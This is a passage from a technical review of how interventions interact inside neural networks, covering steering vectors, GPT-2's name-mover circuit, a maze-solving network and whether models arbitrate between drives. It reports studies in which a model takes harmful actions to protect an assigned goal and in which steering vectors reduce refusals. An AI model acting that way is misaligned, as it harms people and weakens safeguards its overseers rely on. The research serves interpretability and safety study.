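*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* had more success applying vectors at different layers. It combined a vector that changes the language of the answer with one that either makes the model less likely to refuse or shortens the answer. It tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, it applied the language vector at layer 6 and the other vectors at layer 14.

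The vectors for language and for fewer refusals were nearly orthogonal, and on average the pair outperformed written instructions in all four models. The vectors for language and conciseness overlapped slightly in later layers. This pair generally did worse than written instructions, and its results differed greatly between languages. The paper suggests that orthogonality may be a prerequisite for combining vectors.

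The comparison with instructions is weak evidence for this because the two pairs have different baselines. A model easily follows an instruction to answer briefly in German but often rejects an instruction not to refuse, so steering had less room to improve on instructions for the first pair. Another problem is that the overlap between language and conciseness appeared in late layers, while the vectors were added in early and middle ones. When vectors are added at different layers, their cosine at any single layer doesn't fully describe how they interact.

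Results for individual languages gave some support. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the vector for fewer refusals reduced the overall score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. The paper calls this support preliminary and the relationship imperfect. The overall score is also a harmonic mean that gains a component when a second trait is added, so it can fall even if the model's use of the target language stays the same.

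### Rotating instead of adding

*ORBIT* replaces addition with rotation. It builds one subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen traits. For each token, it checks which traits the activation opposes and combines their directions into a target, giving the most opposed traits more weight. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace toward the target, without changing that part's length, and leaves the rest unchanged. An optional boost also adds a vector for each opposed trait.

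The rotation avoids some of the problems with sums because it keeps the activation's length fixed at the point where it acts. Two vectors of length one have a sum of length 1.71 if their cosine is 0.46, but only 1.05 if it is −0.45, so the angle between them affects every later normalization denominator. However, the size and direction of the change a rotation makes depend on the activation, as they do with a projection. Two such interventions can therefore interact even if everything downstream is affine.

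The paper also tested simpler combinations of rotations on Llama-3.2-3B. The scores below run from 0 to 10.

| Method | Empathy | Sycophancy | Conciseness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 | 5.75 | 7.50 |
| Separate rotations, changes summed | 6.88 | 1.88 | 6.06 | 7.63 |
| Rotate for the left trait, then the right | 6.75 | 1.88 | 6.00 | 7.69 |
| Rotate for the right trait, then the left | 7.31 | 2.00 | 5.75 | 7.31 |
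| One rotation in a joint subspace | 8.75 | 3.44 | 6.38 | 7.69 |

The first two traits form one pair and the last two form another. The order of the rotations changed the scores, as it does with successive projections. The paper concludes that the trait rotated last dominates in the first pair, but conciseness did not improve when its rotation came last. Most of these differences are less than half a point, so they may partly be noise.

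The joint rotation did better, especially for empathy and sycophancy, but the shared subspace may not be the only reason. The boost may also have helped, since in a separate test on pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 2.43 without it and 3.51 with it. The rotation also differs from ordinary steering vectors in more than geometry, because it acts at every layer, while experimenters usually add vectors at only a few.

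The angles between vectors did not predict which pair would be harder to combine. The vectors for conciseness and expertise pointed partly in opposite directions, yet summing their separate rotations raised both scores slightly. The same method failed on the sycophancy pair, which the paper describes as less opposed. A cosine from one layer is also an unreliable summary, because some pairs of tones were nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

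Scores for single tones and pairs of tones may also not be directly comparable. On a benchmark of five conversational tones, Llama-3.2-3B's unsteered answers scored 3.80 on average when the target was a single tone and 5.06 when it was a pair. Since there was no steering and each tone appears equally often in both sets of targets, the rise must come from the judging or from the sample of answers. Taking Y(A) from the single-tone results and Y(AB) from the results for pairs could therefore produce an apparent interaction of about one point that has nothing to do with the network.

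### Crowded directions

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether geometry predicts how easily a single vector changes a model's behaviour. They took their vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For each vector, they measured how crowded its surroundings were by averaging its cosine with the 50 nearest vectors in the dictionary. They also looked for the lowest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

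Vectors in crowded regions usually needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the strongest result, and between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. The proposed explanation is cross-talk. Adding a vector with strength s also shifts the readout of a neighbour with cosine c by about s·c, and if the neighbours promote refusal too, many small shifts add up. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered vectors in Gemma-2-9B were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction. This explanation requires overlap but no interaction, since the shifts could just add.

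The relationship disappeared near the end of Gemma-2-2B, and the measures of crowding ranked the vectors but did not predict the strengths they required. In Qwen3-8B, the relationship was absent among the vectors that reached the target, and across all the vectors tested, crowded ones tended to need more strength. Khan and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, so even the strong correlation in Gemma-2-9B doesn't show that crowding predicts how two vectors will combine.

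## Learned backup and suppression within a single task

Normalization, thresholds and overlapping directions make two signals interact regardless of what they represent. Training can also produce interactions that depend on what particular components do. Researchers have mapped these interactions most fully in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model only has to end a sentence with the right name. Some of the attention heads involved seem to back each other up and others seem to work against each other, although the task has no competing goals.

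### The heads that choose the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The main measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

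To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence that had three unrelated names, and let the change reach only chosen later parts of the network. They found a circuit of 26 heads.

| Role | Heads | Described function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
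| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") write to the residual stream at the last token, where the name movers compute their queries. This lowers the name movers' attention to "John". A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and its attention to the correct name averages 0.59.

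### Suppression that improves predictions

The negative name movers appear to counteract the name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident, which would limit the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends to that appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

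Deleting everything the head does except this copy suppression left 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities intact. The head lowers the model's average loss across web text, but it hurts performance on the name task because the repeated token is the right answer.

Copy suppression creates a large interaction because L10H7 has little to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 after the three name movers are ablated. The interaction between ablating the name movers and ablating L10H7 is therefore I = −0.27 − 1.25 = −1.52. This interaction has the same form as anti-erasure, with an attention head in place of the neuron. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation from later heads when the name movers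 are ablated.

### Pure effects and interactions

In activation patching, an experimenter can either run the model on a corrupted sentence, here one with unrelated names, and insert a head's activation from the clean sentence, or run it on the clean sentence and insert the head's activation from the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by an interaction, though researchers often treat them as the same quantity.

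Let Y(0) be the outcome on the corrupted sentence. Intervention A gives the head its clean activation, and B gives everything that bypasses the head its clean values. Doing both reproduces the clean run, so

pure effect = Y(A) − Y(0)

total effect = Y(AB) − Y(B) = pure effect + I.

The total effect is how much the clean run loses when the head is corrupted. This I follows the earlier sign convention and is the same whether the experimenter starts from the corrupted sentence or the clean one. The table gives averages over 1,000 sentence pairs for six of the heads.

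| Head | Role | Pure effect | I | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers task performance by only 0.294, which places it twelfth. Copy suppression probably explains part of the gap. L10H7 can counteract a prediction of "Mary" only by attending to that name in the text. It can do this in the clean sentence, but the corrupted sentence doesn't contain "Mary", so L10H7 can't counteract the prediction that L9H9's clean output creates there. For the name mover L9H6, the interaction is large enough to reverse the sign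 of the average effect, so corrupting the head makes the model slightly better at the task.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish three patterns. The name movers and five of the eight backup heads have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction, a pattern they call backup compensation. The S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name mostly have a pure effect near zero and a positive interaction, so they matter only in the right context. The negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction.

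The second pattern follows largely from how the experiment corrupts the sentence. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name to detect. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting the name movers' attention within it can do little to favour one over the other. In the clean sentence, the S-inhibition heads affect which token the name movers attend to, and therefore what they copy. This is again a product of attention weights and values, but training has determined which heads supply the two factors.

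The sizes in the table therefore depend on which two sentences are compared, as well as on the network. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish, and ranking all heads by total effect or by pure effect gives similar results (a rank correlation of 0.919). With unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The pure effect also varies a lot between sentences, and for 22 of the 26 heads its standard deviation is larger than its average.

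Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved a head's activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. For six heads with different roles, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected if the curvature is constant and the other change stays fixed.

### Which heads interact with each other

Each interaction in the table is between one head and the rest of the network. To see which heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated heads in pairs and groups, replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted sentence. They measure drops in the logit difference, so the table below reverses the signs of their values.

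| Ablated together | I |
|---|---|
| One S-inhibition head and one head that detects the repeated name (36 pairs) | +0.004 to +0.503 |
| One S-inhibition head and one negative name mover (8 pairs) | −0.112 to −0.630 |
| The three name movers and backup head L10H10 | +0.015 |
| The three name movers and backup head L10H1 | −0.017 |
| The three name movers and backup head L9H0 | −0.009 |
| The three name movers and backup head L9H7 | −0.028 |
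| The three name movers and backup head L11H9 | −0.066 |
| The three name movers and backup head L10H6 | −0.097 |
| The three name movers and backup head L10H2 | −0.260 |
| The three name movers and backup head L11H2 | −0.596 |

The positive interactions in the first row come from serial dependence. The heads that detect the repeated name influence the output partly through the S-inhibition heads. Ablating an S-inhibition head removes one of the earlier heads' routes to the output, so ablating one of those heads as well does less damage than it would alone.

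The same S-inhibition heads have negative interactions with the negative name movers. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, presumably because the name movers predict "Mary" less strongly and leave less to suppress. The negative name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name all have positive interactions with the rest of the network, so a score for each head alone would not reveal this difference.

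The last eight rows show that some backup heads are active even when the name movers are intact, contrary to the simple account in which they act only when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues described only four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers. Three of those four, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, barely interact with the name movers and have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. They do interact negatively with the rest of the network, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of redundancy.

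The two backup heads that respond most are less like name movers. L10H2, which attends equally to both names, raises the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 without the name movers. L11H2 attends to "John" and normally favours it, which lowers the logit difference by 0.36, but it raises the difference by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. Together they account for about four-fifths of the summed interaction between the eight backup heads and the name movers.

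### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, so the result doesn't come from a few extreme cases. If ablations only removed useful contributions, ablating every head should have done at least as much damage as ablating the circuit.

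The 118 heads outside the circuit are responsible. Ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they push toward the correct name when the circuit is intact. Ablating them when the circuit is already ablated raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that case they push toward the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is I = +2.52.

This reversal may occur because the 118 heads outside the circuit were trained alongside it and only produce useful output when it supplies their usual input. It could also be read as a sign of competing drives, with the outside heads forming a rival system that the circuit normally suppresses. The four outcomes don't distinguish between these explanations, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the outside heads have a common aim.

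### Programs with almost no interactions

A transformer can also do a task with almost no interaction between its parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns written programs into networks. In 99 of them, every measured interaction between a component and the rest of the network was below 0.00001 in size.

The compiler gives each variable in a program its own dimensions, orthogonal to those of every other variable, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore changes only the operations that use its output. An interaction can occur only if one of those operations also reads another variable that the corrupted input changes, as an operation that compares two counts can. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

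In a trained network, by contrast, two interventions usually affect the same nonlinear operation, because all components share one residual stream and features overlap. Compiled networks are therefore a poor guide to how large interactions will be in trained ones.

### Two layers that cover for each other

Similar patterns appear outside attention heads. In another task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings greater than 32. The outcome measure is the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on sentences whose first year ends in 01.

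Ablating MLP1 lowered the outcome by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so I = −0.216. The interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 was also negative. MLP0's interactions with all three later MLPs were positive, as expected if those MLPs depend on its output.

The paper infers that the functions of MLP1 and MLP2 overlap, so that each partly compensates for the other. This is plausible, but two signals that share a normalization denominator can produce an interaction of the same sign. Establishing the overlap would require evidence about what the two MLPs compute.

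### Removing the name movers and their backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the backup heads as a group in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They set heads' outputs to zero and measured how far the logit difference fell from its intact-model value of 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

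Ablating either group alone has little effect on the model, but ablating both causes a drop of 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate drops (0.58). Treating the ablation of the name movers and the ablation of the backup heads as the two interventions gives I = −(1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30) = −0.72. Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as approximately additive, but they give no figure.

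They also tested whether backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. After ablating the name movers, they ranked the heads by how much each one's effect on the output had grown. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage caused by ablating them, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. When they ablated these sets instead, the figure fell to about 40%.

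Normalization explains only a small part of this growth. With the normalization denominators frozen, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth, and the ranking separated them from other heads even better.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backup heads' response matters for the answer by ablating the name movers while holding the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backup heads do compensate, but other heads do too. After the name movers were ablated, the backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. The contribution of the 133 remaining heads rose slightly more, by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include the two negative name movers, so weaker suppression probably accounts for some of the change.

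These results may be compatible with the finding that most heads resembling name movers barely interact with the actual name movers. A group can interact strongly when only a few of its members do, and L10H2 and L11H2 could account for much of this group's response. The two papers also ablated heads differently. Zeroing a head's output removes everything it writes, while replacing the output with one from a corrupted sentence keeps whatever the head writes for both sentences.

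Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their growth score with a direct measure of how much each head compensates. They did this for four kinds of ablated heads, with three sentence or sequence formats for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12 overall.

### Opposing heads without opposing drives

These interactions follow the heads' roles, which is hard to explain in purely mechanical terms. Ablating three unrelated heads can change the output as much as ablating the name movers, without triggering the backup heads, and an S-inhibition head's interactions change sign depending on which kind of head is ablated with it. However, the unrelated heads were matched to the name movers by the size of the change in the output, not its direction. Name movers and many backup heads write in similar directions, so an interaction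 that depends on angles could still be partly mechanical. Even so, training determined those directions and which heads read the output of which others.

The sign of I doesn't identify the learned relationship between two components either. I is negative for overlapping MLPs, which do similar work. It is also negative for name movers and the head that suppresses their predictions, although they push the same logit in opposite directions.

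L10H7 is the strongest candidate for a separate drive in this circuit, a drive against repetition that competes with a drive to copy. An experimenter can manipulate it on its own, and it lowers the logits of repeated tokens across a wide range of text. However, it is not specific to any word or topic. It acts on whatever the earlier layers predict, and it usually corrects overconfident copying, which improves next-token prediction. If every such correction counted as a drive, a thermostat that switches off its heater at the right temperature would have one drive to heat the room and another to keep it cool.

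The S-inhibition heads more closely resemble arbitration. "Mary" and "John" compete for the name movers' attention, and a learned signal shifts the balance depending on which name the sentence repeats. But the two names are possible answers to one question, and the signal helps the network produce the correct one. The same kind of circuit could in principle select between two drives, so finding such a signal doesn't establish what the options represent.

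## What arbitration between drives would add

To claim that a network arbitrates between drives, a researcher has to show that the network contains drives and that training produced something that weighs them against each other. Several studies provide part of this evidence, but none provides all of it.

### Three requirements

The definition of arbitration contains three claims that experiments can check separately:

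1. The network has two drives. An experimenter can change either one without changing the other, and each steers behaviour toward its own kind of outcome across many situations.
2. A learned state depends on the strengths of both drives and sets how much each one influences the action.
3. Changing that state alone, while both drives keep their strengths, changes which drive governs the action.

A small formula shows what the second claim demands. Let p be the strength of a drive toward action one and q the strength of a drive toward action two. Suppose the logit difference between the two actions is

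Δ = g·p − (1 − g)·q,

where g is a learned state between 0 and 1 that depends on p and q. If an experimenter raises g from 0.5 to 0.8 and holds it there, adding 1 to p raises Δ by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and adding 1 to q lowers Δ by 0.2 instead of 0.5. So g sets how much each drive counts.

Now suppose that Δ = p − q. The drives still compete, and the stronger one wins, but no state changes how much influence each has, because adding 1 to either always moves Δ by 1. Yet Δ depends on both drives, and changing it changes the action. Any network that chooses between two actions has a state like this, which is just its decision. To tell g from Δ, an experimenter has to change the state and check whether strengthening each drive by the same amount as before now has a different effect.

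### One utility with two terms

A network could appear to meet much of this standard without having separate drives. In a comment on Turner's post about the maze network, one reader proposed that the mouse maximizes a single utility, or score:

x + y + 10·[found cheese]

Here x and y are the mouse's coordinates, and the bracket equals 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The reader called the formula "probably very over-simplified". They used it to suggest that the top-right vector changes the network's perception rather than its values, by making the network act as if a path to the corner existed.

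This utility doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of a single objective, since the corner and the cheese are different kinds of outcome. But it needs no arbitration, because finding the cheese is always worth ten squares of movement up or to the right.

For example, suppose one route ends at the cheese, on a square where x + y = 13, and the other ends nearer the corner, on a square where x + y = 20. Intervention A removes the cheese from the network's representation of the maze. Intervention B makes the network represent the second route as reaching a square where x + y = 30.

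| Intervention | Value of corner route | Value of cheese route | Difference | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 23 | −3 | Cheese |
| A | 20 | 13 | +7 | Corner |
| B | 30 | 23 | +7 | Corner |
| Both | 30 | 13 | +17 | Corner |

The interaction is 0 when measured on the difference in value. It is −1 when the outcome is scored as 1 if the mouse takes the corner route and 0 otherwise. A single utility therefore produces additive effects on one measure and a large interaction on another. Two separate drives would produce the same table if the network subtracted one drive's strength from the other's.

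This network also seems to meet the first requirement. An experimenter can change its representations of the cheese and the path separately, and in many mazes each change steers the mouse toward a different place. But both interventions change what the network represents about the maze, not how strongly the mouse pursues anything. A better test would make the mouse pursue the cheese less strongly while the network still represents the cheese in the same place.

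In the formula, that means changing the 10. If the 10 exists only in trained weights spread across the network, no activation corresponds to it, and an experimenter may not be able to change it in isolation. If the network stores it as a separate state, "one utility with two terms" and "two drives" describe the same network. Some other learned state may or may not adjust the exchange rate, and that question remains open.

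An exchange rate can be adjustable without involving arbitration. Suppose the cheese term is multiplied by hunger, which rises with the time since the last meal. Hunger then sets how much the cheese influences behaviour, and changing only hunger changes behaviour. But hunger depends on elapsed time, not on the strengths of two drives, so it fails the second requirement.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network arbitrates between drives, because any rule that scores actions can be written as one utility function. This is true even if the rule's g depends on both p and q. A claim of arbitration is therefore a claim about how the network computes the score.

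### The cheese and the corner

Turner added his two vectors at the same point, about halfway through the maze network, and described the resulting control over the network's goals as "limited but substantial". He judged their combined effect from maps of the mouse's action probabilities at each square and did not calculate I. Even an exact value of I would not show whether the network has two drives, because a single utility can produce additive effects.

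If the two vectors' effects did not add, that would not show arbitration between drives either. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes a network with 15 convolutional layers arranged in IMPALA blocks. The standard form of this design uses ReLUs and max pooling, has no attention heads or layer normalization, and turns the final logits into action probabilities with a softmax. The ReLUs, max pooling and softmax could each make the two vectors interact, whatever the vectors represent.

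Other results are better evidence of what the vectors change. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these track the location of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single activation in one of them, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

They also replaced the activity in all eleven channels with activity from other mazes. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, this changed the most likely action in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry information about where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector probably removes some of that information, which is different from weakening a drive to reach the cheese.

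The evidence on the top-right vector is mixed. A vector from one maze often worked in another, which would be surprising if it encoded a particular path. However, vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. This fits better with the vector marking a place in the image than with it strengthening a general pull toward the corner.

The network's choices depend on the situation. A statistical model given three distances from each of about 5,000 mazes predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. One of the three distances was the straight line from the decision point to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps.

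The proposed utility has no term for either distance, so taken literally it doesn't explain this result. A utility that discounted cheese by the number of steps needed to reach it wouldn't either, because straight-line distance should then make no further difference. But a single utility could still fit the data if the network detects distant cheese less reliably.

When the activity in the cheese channels was replaced, the mouse went to the substituted location if that location was close to the top-right corner and ignored it if it was far from the corner, much as it does with real cheese. The mechanism that settles the choice therefore seems to use the represented location, so it probably lies later in the network than these channels. The study did not identify this mechanism, so the second and third requirements remain untested.

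### Recalled facts against the prompt

Researchers have studied competition more closely in language models, but usually competition between sources of information. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete the second sentence by recalling the fact, "Apple", or by copying "Google". GPT-2 Small favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

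The two heads that most favoured the fact, L11H10 and L10H7 (the copy-suppression head from the name task), attended to the copied word and lowered its logit without raising the fact's. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention weights on that word by five, the fact scored higher than the copied word in about half of the prompts. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its share of factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

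Changing a couple of attention weights often changes which answer the model gives, which meets the third requirement. But if the heads compared the prompt with facts stored in the model, they should not suppress a true statement. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one. GPT-2 gave the correct answer less often as they increased the same attention weights, in under 90% of prompts with a multiplier of five and under 70% with a multiplier of ten. The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

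Much of the apparent recall may also be copying. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the correct answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains "Nintendo". With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In many cases the model probably switched from copying one word in the prompt to copying another. The same changes to randomly chosen heads mostly left the original copied answer in place, so the effect does depend on which heads are changed.

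Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main results for both models but found that the prompt's wording mattered about as much as the heads. They replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows GPT-2 Small's answers as shares of all prompts of each kind.

| Prompt | Attention weights | Fact | Copied word | Other |
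|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | Unchanged | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Sentence to complete | Multiplied by five | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question | Unchanged | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question | Multiplied by five | 64% | 4% | 32% |

If we treat the rewording as a second intervention, its interaction with the change to the heads is −0.26 on the share of factual answers, but only −0.03 on the log ratio of factual to copied answers. The two kinds of prompt came from different sets of facts, so the near-zero figure may be partly luck. Still, two influences can look redundant on one measure and independent on another, even in a case that researchers describe as a competition.

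The heads also mattered less in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where disabling the one head that strongly favoured the copied word, or strengthening the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. In all three models, the fact and the copied word are rival answers to one question, so the competition is between sources of information, not drives.

### The developer's instruction against the user's

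Conflicting instructions come closer to conflicting aims. Chatbots usually receive a system message from the developer before the user's message, and the two can conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. The models almost always followed either instruction when given it alone. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in another model.

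A linear classifier applied to the residual stream just before Llama began its answer predicted which instruction Llama would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 (chance is 0.50). A classifier given only which instructions the prompt contained, how they were worded and which message each was in reached 0.80. The stream therefore contains more information about the outcome than these properties of the prompt do. But accurate prediction doesn't show whether the state in the stream sets the influence of each instruction or records the decision.

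The researchers then tried to change the outcome on four of the pairs. They trained one classifier per pair, averaged the classifiers' four directions, and added the result to the stream at layer 12. Among answers that were not broken text, the share that followed the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 0.156. An experimenter may therefore be able to read the outcome from a state that does not control it.

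Results for individual pairs of instructions also cast doubt on whether the vector shifts authority from the user to the developer. If it did, it should increase compliance with the system message whichever of the two instructions the system message contains. This happened for bulleted versus numbered lists and for two opening greetings. For JSON versus plain text and past versus present tense, compliance rose to 0.85 and 0.95 respectively with the instructions in one arrangement, but stayed near zero when they were swapped. A vector that pushed the model toward one format and one tense would produce the same pattern.

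Each instruction in this study is a style request that applies to one conversation, so it doesn't qualify as a drive. General tendencies to obey developers and to obey users would be better candidates, because they apply across conversations. But the experiment moved the model along a single axis between the two tendencies and didn't strengthen one while holding the other fixed. It also didn't test whether the vector changes the influence of each instruction or only shifts the decision.

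### A report against the model's own estimate

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the term "epistemic arbitration" for how a model combines outside evidence with an answer it already favours. For example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator tool reports 137. Their formula for the log-odds of the reported answer against another answer is

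final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + t,

where t is the push from the report and w is the weight that the model's initial estimate keeps. A model that updated its estimate by the rules of probability would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured values lay between 0.20 and 0.65.

This formula produces an interaction even when the effects are measured in log-odds. Suppose the initial log-odds are 0, A raises them by 2, and B presents a report with t = 3 and w = 0.4. The final log-odds are 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 3.8 with both, so I = −1.2. The report reduces the influence of the initial estimate, much as g reduces the influence of a drive. A learned computation can therefore set the relative weight of two influences when both are evidence about the same answer.

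The paper also distinguishes checking an answer from using the result of the check. Models could correctly reject a wrong answer to a logic problem when asked to check it, yet they adopted the same rejected answers 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In Llama, an answer's validity could be read from a direction in the activations, but steering along that direction had almost no effect on the final answer. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did change the final answer. A state that seems well suited to weighing evidence may therefore have little effect on the decision, so the third requirement needs its own experiment.

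### Assigned goals against harm

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is the study closest to a conflict between drives. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 choices, one for each pairing of 14 goals with 18 harms. In each, the model could cause the harm to preserve the goal, or refuse and give up the goal. The outcome measure was the logit of the harmful answer minus the logit of the refusal, so the output softmax did not affect it.

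They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They used these comparisons to score every goal for importance and every harm for severity. They then tested how well the scores predicted choices they had not used to fit the formula.

| Formula for the logit difference | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
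| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
| Importance and severity, added | 0.558 |
| The same, with an interaction term | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for each goal and harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, with an interaction between goals and harms | 0.888 |

A more important goal pushes the model toward the harmful answer by roughly the same amount whatever the harm. The goal's importance and the harm trade off with little interaction, as with a fixed exchange rate between two goods. Someone who treated non-additivity as the sign of competing drives would miss this trade-off. The effects are not exactly additive, since the interaction in the last row explains about two-fifths of the variation that the additive version in the row above leaves unexplained.

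The conflict is between a goal, which is an instruction given in the prompt, and a reluctance to cause harm, which probably comes from training and applies to many harms. The reluctance is therefore a better candidate for a drive. But the researchers varied only the text of the prompts, so they did not test whether the model has separate internal states for the goal and the harm.

A second experiment shows why control over behaviour is not enough. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a single token, then acted using a tool. Sometimes the researchers inserted this token themselves. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. The token normally depends on both the goal and the harm, and changing it alone changes the action. But like Δ in the formula, it only reflects the outcome of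 the trade-off and does not set how much the goal or the harm counts.

The trade-off also changed with the form of the answer. When the researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the model chose the harmful option in 48% of free-text answers and 74% of answers written as tool calls. In a simulated mailbox, where it had to find the relevant facts itself, it chose the harmful option in 3% of attempts, mainly because 84% ended in neither harm nor refusal. A drive should push in the same direction across such settings, so an experiment in only one of them would be weak evidence for the first requirement.

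### Normalization as a means of arbitration

The distinction between mechanical interactions and arbitration faces an objection from neuroscience. Many neuroscientists think that brains use divisive normalization, which divides each neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Researchers have proposed that this explains how stimuli compete for attention and how the values of options compete during a choice. If they are right, brains weigh options using a shared denominator, so tracing an interaction in an artificial network to a denominator does not rule out arbitration.

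Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, give a model of this process. When activity has settled, the neuron for option i has the response

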